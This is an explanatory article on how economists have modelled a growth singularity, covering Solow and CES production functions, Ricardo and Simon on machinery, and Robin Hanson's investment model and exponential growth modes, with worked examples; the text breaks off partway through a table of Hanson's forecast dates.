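# How economists came to model the singularity, from growth modes to automation theory

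## What do economists mean by growth, and what would a singularity be in their terms?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of the goods and services that people produce. Economists usually measure that value for a country as gross domestic product (GDP); the worldwide total is gross world product. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve technology so fast that past trends are no longer a guide to what follows. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists developed the idea, mostly without economics. Between 1998 and about 2017, a few economists expressed it as equations about output, workers and machines, and asked what would have to be true for growth to speed up sharply. They were Robin Hanson of George Mason University, William Nordhaus of Yale, and the team of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

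Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and it is easiest to picture by its doubling time, the years a quantity takes to double. For low rates, this is about 70 divided by the yearly rate in percent, so an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent and 23 years at 3 percent. The rule is less accurate at higher rates. At 20 percent it gives 3.5 years, while the correct figure is 3.8. Small differences in the rate compound into large differences in income. Over 150 years, 2 percent growth multiplies income by about 20 and 3 percent growth by about 84.

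### Capital, labour and technology

A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs. Economists often start with the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between zero and one. If markets pay each input what its last unit adds to output, α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital.

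Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. If α is one third, close to the American figure for the later twentieth century, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. Each further unit of capital adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. If one unit of capital yields one unit of output, the second adds 0.26, the third 0.18 and the fourth 0.15.

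In the growth model Robert Solow published in 1956, people save a fixed fraction of output and turn it into new capital, while a fixed fraction of the old capital wears out each year. Suppose they save 20 percent, 5 percent wears out, and labour and technology both stay at 1, so that output is the cube root of capital. With 8 units of capital, output is 2. Saving then adds 0.4 units of capital and wear removes 0.4, so capital and output stay constant. From any lower starting point, capital grows towards 8 units, more slowly as it gets closer. If people doubled their saving rate, capital would climb to about 23 units and output to 2.8, and then growth would stop again.

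So in this model, long-run income growth has to come from technology rather than saving. If A improves at a steady rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). This is faster than technology improves, because a richer economy also buys more machines. If α is one third, for example, technology growth of 1.33 percent a year raises output per worker by 2 percent a year. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, reports a breakdown of this kind for American business. Output per hour rose 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and 2.0 points of that came from total factor productivity, the growth that measured capital and labour do not explain. The Solow model takes improvements in technology as given, which seriously limits its use for studying whether growth could speed up.

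Much also depends on α staying below one. If α equals one, each extra machine adds as much output as the last, and saving alone can sustain growth. If α is above one, growth accelerates without limit. If machines could do all the work that people do, labour would drop out of the formula and α would equal one. The Foundation for American Innovation objects in *The limits to explosive growth* that some well-known forecasts of explosive growth are a trivial consequence of this knife-edge condition.

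### How easily one input replaces another

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people change the ratio in which they use two things when the relative price changes by one percent.

Butter and margarine plausibly have a high elasticity of substitution. If margarine gets cheaper, many households switch to it, and its share of spending on spreads rises. Cars and tyres have a low elasticity. A car needs four tyres whatever they cost, so when tyres get cheaper, their share of spending on motoring falls. Economists often call two things substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. At exactly one, the change in quantities offsets the change in price and spending shares stay the same, which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

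For other values there is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a weight between zero and one, and the elasticity equals 1/(1−ρ). A positive ρ makes capital and labour substitutes, a negative ρ makes them complements, and as ρ approaches zero the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The value of ρ has little effect while both inputs grow together but a large effect when only one grows, as the following figures show for one unit of labour, with A at 1 and a at one half.

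| Units of capital | Output, elasticity 2 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | just under 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million machines per worker cannot quite double output, because labour becomes the bottleneck. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "weak link" production function in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The elasticity also affects how income is divided. At 100 units of capital, the owners of capital receive 91 percent of income if the elasticity is 2 and 1 percent if it is 0.5.

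Nordhaus (2017) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the effect of computers on growth depends mainly on this elasticity. If computing power easily replaces other inputs, its rapid progress spreads to the whole economy; otherwise, further progress in computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth.

People and machines can be substitutes within a task but complements across tasks. Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the example of designing, building and marketing a product. These tasks are mostly complements, since doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. Within a single task, though, a person and a machine may be substitutes, and paying for both can waste money. Better machines therefore push wages down for people whose tasks they take over and up for people who do the remaining tasks.

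### The facts a theory must match

GDP per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of close to 2 percent a year, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, after correcting for inflation. The rate varied a little. Jones gives 1.76 percent for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent for 1929 to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones still puts the rate at roughly 2 percent over 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all fall within that period, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate, as Jones remarks in a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

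Economists tend to treat such steady growth as normal, but David Roodman (2020) argues in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that standard models produce it only when modelers assume it. Earlier history doesn't fit the pattern either. In Western Europe, income per person took from the year 1 to about 1820 to double.

A theory must also account for capital's share of income. Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 list of "stylized facts", restated by Jones and Romer (2010), included the claim that capital and labour receive stable shares of national income. American figures fit this claim for the rest of the century, with capital's share averaging 34.2 percent between 1948 and 2000 in the data that Jones uses. That share had reached 38.7 percent by 2012 and has kept rising since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a record low for workers' share in *Labor share at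 its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Workers had received 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The official labour share index, which the database FRED publishes as *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter. These numbers come from a different series than Jones's, so only the direction of change is comparable.

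Kaldor's fact therefore holds for most of the twentieth century but not after it. Productivity growth shows no comparable break. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, an ordinary rate by post-war standards.

### What counts as a singularity

For Hanson, a singularity is a jump from one steady growth rate to a much faster steady rate. By this definition, the Industrial Revolution was a singularity. According to estimates in the IEEE Spectrum article, it cut the doubling time of world output from about 900 years to about 15, and another such jump might cut it to between a week and a month. After the jump, growth is exponential again and output stays finite.

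Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year, a measurable threshold at which the economy doubles every 3.8 years. Elsewhere in the same paper, he uses the word for a much stronger condition, a growth rate that rises without limit. An economy that grew at 25 percent a year forever would pass the threshold but not meet the stronger condition.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date. For example, if growth starts at 3 percent and the rate itself rises by 2 percent a year, to 3.06 percent, then 3.12, it passes Nordhaus's threshold after about 96 years and exceeds 150 percent after two centuries. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Futurists have not always made clear which type they expect. Aghion and colleagues read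 the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and Ray Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to around 2045, as predicting Type I.

Growth can meet some of these definitions without meeting others. A world economy that doubled every month would be a singularity for Hanson and would exceed Nordhaus's threshold many times over, but it would be neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion because its doubling time would be constant.

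### Infinity at a finite date

A simple equation can produce a Type II singularity. Suppose output y grows at a rate of s × y^B, where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, which is called hyperbolic growth. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from figures for gross world product that go back to 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent.

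To find out when this ends, follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. A line of calculus shows that it falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. Something that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite time, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. Dividing the starting value by the yearly fall gives the waiting time, and since the initial growth rate is s times the initial y^B, the answer simplifies to:

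years to infinity = 1 / (B × initial growth rate)

With B at 0.55 and initial growth of 3 percent, the time to the singularity is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Constant 3 percent growth over the same period would multiply output by about six.

| Years elapsed | Growth rate, hyperbolic case | Output, hyperbolic case | Output, constant 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 5.9% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
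| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 55 | 32% | 76 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 300% | 4,300 | 6.0 |

Most of the divergence comes in the last decade, and growth crosses Nordhaus's 20 percent only about nine years before the singularity. After ten years, growth would be 3.6 percent, a difference that ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide. The date is also sensitive to the initial growth rate, and starting at 2 percent would put it 91 years away.

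No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, and Roodman grants that a projection of infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics. Some limit that the formula leaves out, perhaps energy or natural resources, would have to slow growth before the projected date. The formula doesn't show how large the economy would be when that happened.

### The main works by date

- **1998:** Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first drafted that September, describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of constant growth, each far faster than the one before.
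- **2001:** Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts machines that can do human work into a growth model and finds that wages may fall, although human incomes could still rise if people kept a constant fraction of capital, a condition that *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) quotes.
- **2008:** Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* brings both arguments to a general audience and names brain emulation, the computer simulation of a particular human brain, as the likeliest trigger.
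- **2015:** Nordhaus circulates the first draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which looks for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics, and revises it in January 2017.
- **2016:** Hanson's book *The Age of Em* works out what an economy run by brain emulations might look like.
- **2017:** Aghion, Jones and Jones present *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and derives conditions under which growth would explode.

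## Why did economists leave runaway growth alone until 1998, and what did the first analysis require?

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* traces economists' argument about machines that replace workers back to 1821. That argument was mostly about jobs and wages, and economists were slow to ask whether machines could also make growth run away. Several came close, but each kept some assumption that held the growth rate at ordinary levels.

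### Ricardo's machine

In 1821 David Ricardo, a highly regarded British economist, withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. In a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he considers a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000.

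One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages, and more than half the workers lose their jobs. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year, half the previous output, to keep his profit at £2,000.

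The economist J. R. McCulloch, an admirer of Ricardo, was appalled. According to Ishii's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018), McCulloch held that capitalists install machines only to make goods more cheaply. Buyers then have money left over, and spending it creates work for the people the machines displaced. Ricardo replied with an example, which appears in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo* (Online Library of Liberty). A clothmaker who produces 10,000 yards at £2 a yard and pays his workers 9,000 of them is left with £2,000. A machine that cuts his output to 3,000 yards but lets him keep 1,500 raises his profit to £2,250, even if the price falls to £1.50.

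Later critics, notably the economist Knut Wicksell, thought this was impossible in an efficient market, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), Samuelson used an example about robots to show that Wicksell was wrong. Ricardo had assumed that population adjusts until wages are just enough to live on. If so, an invention can raise rent and interest but reduce the population, and total wages can fall by more than rent and interest rise. Total output then shrinks even though every market clears.

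Ricardo's own figures need further assumptions. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) find that the figures hold if the machine is useful only on land better than the worst in cultivation. The worst land sets the rate of profit, so the machine leaves it at 10 percent. A machine for making the cloth workers wear would normally change that rate, and the example would then work only if the old and new methods were about equally profitable. Freni and Salvadori regard such strong assumptions as a way to isolate the effect and do not conclude that it is rare.

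Ricardo also expected a recovery. Lower prices would make it easier to save out of profits, savings would become new capital, and in time that capital would employ as many people as before. This is close to a theory of growth driven by machines. But Ricardo assumed that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and that people must also help to make it, so more capital always meant more demand for workers. If machines could make and run other machines, capital could accumulate without more workers. In his letter to McCulloch he did imagine steam engines that arrived ready made and worked without human labour, but he thought of them as a gift from God and remarked only that they would harm no class of people.

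### Keynes and Simon

At the start of the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes described technological unemployment in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). It arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary. He also thought that within his readers' lifetimes, all farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort.

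Keynes's growth forecast was much less dramatic. He predicted that living standards in advancing countries would be four to eight times as high after a hundred years, or growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. The upper figure is about the average American rate since 1870. He allowed that far greater progress was possible, but he reasoned from compound interest at a constant rate and had no mechanism to raise that rate. He was more interested in what people would do once they had enough, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week might keep them content. Nordhaus remarks that people still show no sign of having enough goods or leisure, though the hundred years are nearly over.

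Herbert Simon came closer still, since he was both an economist and a pioneer of computer science. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965) he wrote that "computers will be able to do anything a man can do" within his own time. Yet he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus finds these two views hard to reconcile and traces the difficulty to one step in Simon's argument.

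Simon started from the fact that under competition, the price of a product equals what its maker pays for labour and capital. Suppose a product sells for $1, with 80 cents going to workers and 20 cents to the owners of capital. An invention then halves the labour needed. At the old wage the product costs 60 cents to make, so firms compete for workers and capital until the cost is back at $1. Simon thought people would supply new capital readily at about the existing interest rate, while the number of workers was more or less fixed. Wages would therefore take up the whole gain and double, leaving capital's share at 20 percent.

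An invention that replaces workers with machines can raise capital's share of income. Suppose the product now needs a quarter of the labour and three times the capital. At the old wage and interest rate, it costs 20 cents in labour and 60 cents in capital. Wages again double before the cost returns to $1, but capital's share has risen from 20 to 60 percent. Nordhaus identifies Simon's mistake as assuming that this share would stay nearly constant.

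The assumption affects growth as well as the division of income. In the earlier Solow example, output per worker grew at 2 percent a year with a capital share of one third. With a share of 0.6 it would grow at 3.3 percent, and with 0.9 at 13 percent. Kaldor's evidence of stable shares supported Simon's assumption, but it was a poor guide to a world where computers could do everything people do.

Simon and one of his reviewers, the economist Robert Heilbroner, argued about the effects of steady growth, and even Simon's ordinary growth rate seemed extravagant to Heilbroner. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his calculation that if growth were 3 percent a year, as Simon assumed, the average family would receive $224,000 after a century. Heilbroner doubted that people would want so much and expected some ceiling on demand. Simon (1966) replied that he foresaw no difficulty in spending $28,000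 a year, the average he projected for 2006, and that the world's economic problems would be ones of scarcity for at least two generations.

### Explosive cases in growth theory

In the 1980s economists began to build models that could produce runaway growth, though few wanted them to. Paul Romer's papers of 1986 and 1990 belong to a family known as endogenous growth models. Unlike the Solow model, they treat technology as something that people produce, using up resources that they could have put to other uses. Nordhaus gives a simplified version. Society devotes a fraction λ of output Y to invention, and the new technology it gets each year is (λ × Y)^β, where β measures how strongly invention responds to the resources put into it. If output is simply technology A times labour L, then the growth rate of technology is:

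λ^β × A^(β−1) × L^β

If β is below one, each further percentage gain in technology is harder to achieve, and growth continues only as long as the workforce grows. With β at 0.5 and a workforce growing by 1 percent a year, technology growth also settles at 1 percent a year. If β equals one, the growth rate is proportional to the workforce, so doubling the workforce doubles it. If β is above one, growth accelerates even when the workforce is constant. The formula then becomes the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with B equal to β − 1. Starting from 2 percent growth with β at 1.5, output becomes infinite after 100 years.

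Economists treated this result as a curiosity for two reasons. First, a β above one means that doubling the effort put into invention more than doubles the amount invented, while economists usually expect diminishing returns. Nordhaus refers readers to two 1995 papers by Charles Jones for the weaknesses of such models. Second, productivity growth had not accelerated. This was hard to reconcile even with a β of exactly one, because growth should then have risen along with the workforce, but the American rate had stayed steady.

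Economists therefore generally chose assumptions that gave steady growth. Hanson describes this practice and follows it in his own paper on machine intelligence, where he assumes diminishing returns to all inputs so that growth cannot accelerate forever. In some models of the distant past, a growing population sped up invention, but models of modern economies mostly kept growth steady. Even Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation kept growth bounded. Steady growth fits the American record well but, as Roodman's objection implies, models that assume it are little help in understanding what could end it.

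### Hanson's supply and demand for capital

Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while the world's consumption per person had doubled about every 35. Many technology enthusiasts expected economic growth to catch up. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a new technology would have to do to make the economy grow explosively.

His answer explains growth through the supply of and demand for investment. Technology determines which projects are possible and what returns they offer, while human nature determines how much people will invest at a given return. Capital here means anything that helps to make what people want, including skills, so a musician's training counts as capital and a concert as a product. In this model, A stands for a rate of return instead of the level of technology, as it did earlier.

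| Letter | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| g | yearly growth of world consumption per person | 2% |
| n | yearly growth of world population | 1.4% |
| p | discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down the future | 3% |
| a | risk aversion, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | yearly return that investors receive | 5% |
| A | total yearly return on invested capital, including gains to other people | 10% |
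| i | "internality", the fraction of the total return that the investor gets | 0.5 |
| s | savings, the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital | 0.34 |

The first equation describes the supply of capital:

r = p + a × g

The compensation people want for waiting is p. They also want a higher return if they expect to be richer later, because an extra unit of consumption will then be worth less to them. When a is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit. For 1995 the required return is 3 + 1 × 2, or 5 percent.

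Hanson expects p and a to stay much the same because he thinks evolution shaped them. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should lead parents to value resources for a child one generation later half as much as resources for themselves now. With a generation of 23 years, that is a discount rate of about 3 percent a year.

The other two equations connect this return to the productivity of capital and to growth:

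r = i × A

g + n = s × A

The rental equation, r = i × A, gives investors' return r as a fraction i of the total return A, because investors seldom keep everything their projects yield. If other firms copy an invention, for example, part of the benefit goes to them. Hanson sets i at 0.5, somewhat arbitrarily, so a total return of 10 percent gives investors 5 percent. The accounting equation, g + n = s × A, gives the growth of the whole economy as the fraction of capital that people invest, s, times the total return. For 1995 that is 0.34 × 10, or 3.4 percent, of which population growth accounts for 1.4 percentage points and growth per person for 2.

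To combine the three, put i × A in place of r in the supply equation and s × A − n in place of g. This gives i × A = p + a × (s × A − n), and collecting the terms in A gives:

A = (p − a × n) / (i − a × s)

For 1995, the numerator is 3 − 1.4, or 1.6 percent, and the denominator is 0.5 − 0.34, or 0.16, so A is 10 percent. As s rises towards 0.5, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the return rises sharply.

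| Savings s | Total return A | Investors' return r | Growth per person g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% |

In the last row, consumption per person doubles in roughly a year. (The growth figures come from the accounting equation, because the final formula that Hanson prints for g actually gives g + n. His appendix also states one condition as p < a × n where his own figures need p > a × n.)

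The table gives the return investors would require before saving each fraction. Saving more would not by itself make the world grow at 77 percent, because technology must also supply projects that pay that return. Hanson represents technology by a demand curve, A(s), the return on the worst project that people would undertake if they invested the fraction s. People do the best projects first, so the curve normally slopes down. The economy settles where the demand curve meets the supply curve.

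This gives the economy a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode the supply curve is fairly flat, and better technology mainly leads people to save more, with little effect on the rate of return. In the fast mode people are already investing nearly as much as they can, and better technology raises returns and growth directly.

### Three conditions for an explosion

Hanson derives three conditions for growth far above the discount rate.

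- **Investment must on balance benefit people other than the investor.** In symbols, i must be less than a. Savings have to come close to i/a, and s cannot exceed one. If i were 1.2, so that investors gained partly at other people's expense, growth would peak at 6.6 percent even if people used all their capital to make more capital.
- **Savings must be close to i/a.** With Hanson's values this means close to half of all capital. Population growth must also stay well below the discount rate. If it doubled to 2.8 percent, the last row of the table would show growth of 7 percent rather than 77.
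- **The worst project that anyone undertakes must pay extremely well.** In the last row it returns 160 percent a year, sixteen times the figure for 1995.

Hanson considers the last condition the hardest to meet. The technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital. If it made only a few industries extremely productive, people would still invest in ordinary projects elsewhere, and those projects would set the rate of return.

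### Races and bottlenecks

Hanson argues that a few spectacular projects would do little to raise the average return, and so growth, because competition uses up most of their excess return. Hardly anyone owns a long-term right to carry out a particular project, such as designing a new kind of car or colonizing the moon. As technology improves and markets grow, an untried project becomes more attractive every year. It might eventually pay very well if everyone waited, but whoever waits risks losing it to a rival, so somebody starts as soon as it promises the ordinary market return.

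Microsoft is one of his examples. Its position in operating systems gave it many lucrative investments that nobody else could make. But it had won that position in open competition, and its competitors had tried harder because they could see how valuable it would be. So if people see a new technology coming, it may make a moderate number of projects far more productive without changing the growth rate. To raise the growth rate in the slow mode, it has to create many additional projects worth doing.

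The need for breadth raises the problem of bottlenecks. Most production uses many inputs, including land, energy, raw materials, specialized workers and machines, distribution, legal judgments and official permits. A large improvement in one input usually improves the final product only a little, and the input that improves most slowly ends up limiting the rest. Cheap computers, for example, had not made it much quicker to train people who understood both computers and the business that used them. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay to transport it, which Hanson says accounts for most of the price. Other economists have since tried to measure how severe such bottlenecks are.

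Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into the fast mode. He thought the world would take a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. He left the possibility open, but asked anyone who expected such a technology to explain in standard economic terms why it would meet the conditions. His argument is stronger against the idea that the economy must speed up simply because computing does than against machines that could do human work in general, because several of the bottlenecks he listed, such as training and legal judgment, are themselves human work.

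### Where the date of 2150 comes from

Hanson thought it more plausible that all new technologies together would slowly move the economy into the fast mode, in about 150 years. The date comes from the ratio s/i, which measures how close savings are to the explosive level. When a is 1, explosive growth begins as the ratio approaches 100 percent. Dividing the accounting equation by the rental equation shows that s/i equals (g + n)/r, so the ratio can be estimated from these rates without guessing i.

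| Year | Countries with data | Growth per person g | Population growth n | Savings ratio s/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1995 | over 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68% |

The ratio rose by a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 32 points would take about 150 years, until around 2150. Hanson calls the growth estimate for 1750 very crude and describes an explosion around 2150 as possible but not obvious. He also worries about how little anyone knows about i, since an explosion would be impossible if investment harmed other people on balance.

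The trend also depends on growth more than it appears to. Hanson had no direct measurements of r, so he calculated it as 3 percent plus g. The ratio therefore rises only because growth per person and population growth had both risen since 1750. If both stayed at their 1995 rates, the ratio would stay at 68 percent and the fast mode would never arrive. If population growth fell back to its 1905 rate of 0.9 percent and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop to 58 percent. To stay on the trend with population growth unchanged, growth per person would have to reach about 5 percent by 2055 and 13 percent by 2105.

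## Has the world economy grown in a sequence of exponential modes?

Hanson's second approach to explosive growth, also from 1998, relied on historical data rather than a theory of investment. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to a record of world output and asked what the next period of steady growth would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. He calls each period a growth mode, in which one process sets the pace until a faster one takes over. Hanson revised the paper several times until December 2000, and the fits and forecasts below are mostly from May 2000.

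Historians had long divided the past into hunting, farming and industry, and a few researchers had drawn exponential curves beside population data. Hanson knew of nobody who had formally fitted a sequence of exponentials. Roodman, writing for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, credits him as the first to study economic output rather than population over such a long period.

### Estimating output before anyone measured it

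Hanson took most of his data from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, by the Berkeley economist J. Bradford De Long (1998). De Long multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. He used Angus Maddison's income figures from 1820 onward and inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed the same relation held earlier, when most people lived near subsistence and population grew faster whenever incomes rose a little.

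With this method, income per person stays between $331 and $722 until 1800. World population rose 225-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, while income per person only doubled. For nearly all of its length, the output series is therefore a population series with small adjustments for income per person.

De Long made another adjustment that matters more for recent growth. He reckoned that about three quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and that ordinary statistics leave out the benefit of having them. He therefore multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by four, a step he calls "somewhat arbitrary". Hanson used the adjusted series, in which world output rose 37-fold during the twentieth century rather than 19-fold.

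De Long took his three population figures for dates before 10,000 BC from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, which Hanson considered speculation. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC.

De Long notes that most population estimates agree closely, but that this does not make them correct. Still, there was little else to use. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) names only De Long's series and Maddison's as attempts to estimate long-run world growth using something close to best practice.

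### Two ways to combine the modes

Hanson's first model adds four exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. The slowest is the largest at first, and each faster one later becomes the largest in turn. He fitted the model to the logarithm of output, so that a given percentage error counts equally in every era.

The four terms have doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two appear to correspond to hunting and farming, and the last to modern industry. The 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, is harder to interpret. Hanson thought it appeared only because the transition from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of exponentials to reproduce.

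His second model drops that term and combines three exponentials with a CES function:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a is the transition power. If a equals 1, the formula reduces to the plain sum. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a), so a determines how suddenly the new mode takes over.

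| Size of new mode relative to old | Its weight if a = 2.4 | Its weight if a = 1 | Its weight if a = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | almost 0% | 0.1% | 34% |
| One tenth | 0.4% | 9% | 45% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 99.6% | 91% | 55% |
| A thousand times | almost 100% | 99.9% | 66% |

Hanson's best fit has a power of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. So farming hardly affected growth until it was nearly as large as hunting, and then took over completely. Industry already had a third of the weight in overall growth when it was a thousandth the size of the farming economy, but it would have only two thirds when it was a thousand times as large as the farming economy.

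Hanson describes farming as a substitute for hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, and industry as a complement to farming, since better farms freed workers for factories and factories improved farms. He puts the dividing line between substitutes and complements at a power of 1, whereas economists normally put it at 0, where the elasticity of substitution equals one. A power of 0.094 gives an elasticity of 1.1, close to the Cobb-Douglas case.

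| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Growth it added | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 doublings by 2000 | 0.094 |

The hunting figure is easy to check. Growing from 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

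Both models fit well, with an average error of 1.8 percent for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7 percent for the CES version. Hanson also fitted a simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinite output in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors his own models, because each has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola needs only two or three.

### An industrial mode that begins in 2020

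The date of 2020 in the table looks like a misprint, and the programmer Hal Finney at first thought it was one. The date was 2019 in an earlier version. In a mailing list reply to Hanson, Finney (2000) asked whether farming could really still be larger than industry when farmers were a tiny percentage of Americans. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years.

Hanson accepts that the old mode can't literally be farming and must also include much of the economy outside it. He looked for something that was growing at the new rate before the whole economy did, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. Perhaps seeds and tools spread from neighbour to neighbour in the old mode, while knowledge spreads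 through networks of specialists in the new one. Hanson says the similar growth rates are only weak evidence for this.

Robin Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode does not start earlier because it may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Another possibility is that a larger economy offers more chances to discover the next mode. Many processes, such as improvements in computer hardware, grow faster than the economy for a time, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. On this view, writing, printing and electricity were each part of a mode and did not change its growth rate.

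### From past speed-ups to a doubling time in weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the speed-up at every transition comes from the same distribution, so past speed-ups can serve as a sample. Two transitions between economic modes are a very small sample, so he added an earlier one by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Fossils suggest that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years.

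If the economy is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, dividing 329 weeks by one of the past speed-ups gives the doubling time of the next growth mode.

| Past transition | Speed-up | As a power of 2 | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 152 times | 7.3 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 246 times | 7.9 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 144 times | 7.2 | 2.3 weeks |

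Hanson worked from unrounded numbers, so the divisions can differ slightly from his in the last digit. An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows by a factor of nearly seven million in a year.

The sum of four exponentials gives much less uniform results, with speed-ups ranging from under 4 to about 270 and a next doubling time that could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson preferred the CES model, but its total squared error was only 8.5 percent smaller. Although the two models fit almost equally well, the forecast doubling time is a matter of weeks under the CES model and could be as long as four years under the sum of exponentials.

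### When would it arrive?

Hanson estimated the date in a similar way, by assuming that industry will last through as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. One version counts how many times a mode doubles while it is the largest. Farming was the largest mode from 4856 BC to 2020, which is about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. Industry would complete the same number in 48 years and give way around 2067. The other version measures how much each mode added to world output beyond what earlier modes would have produced alone.

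| What stays the same | Model | Dates from economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth added to output | Sum of four | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
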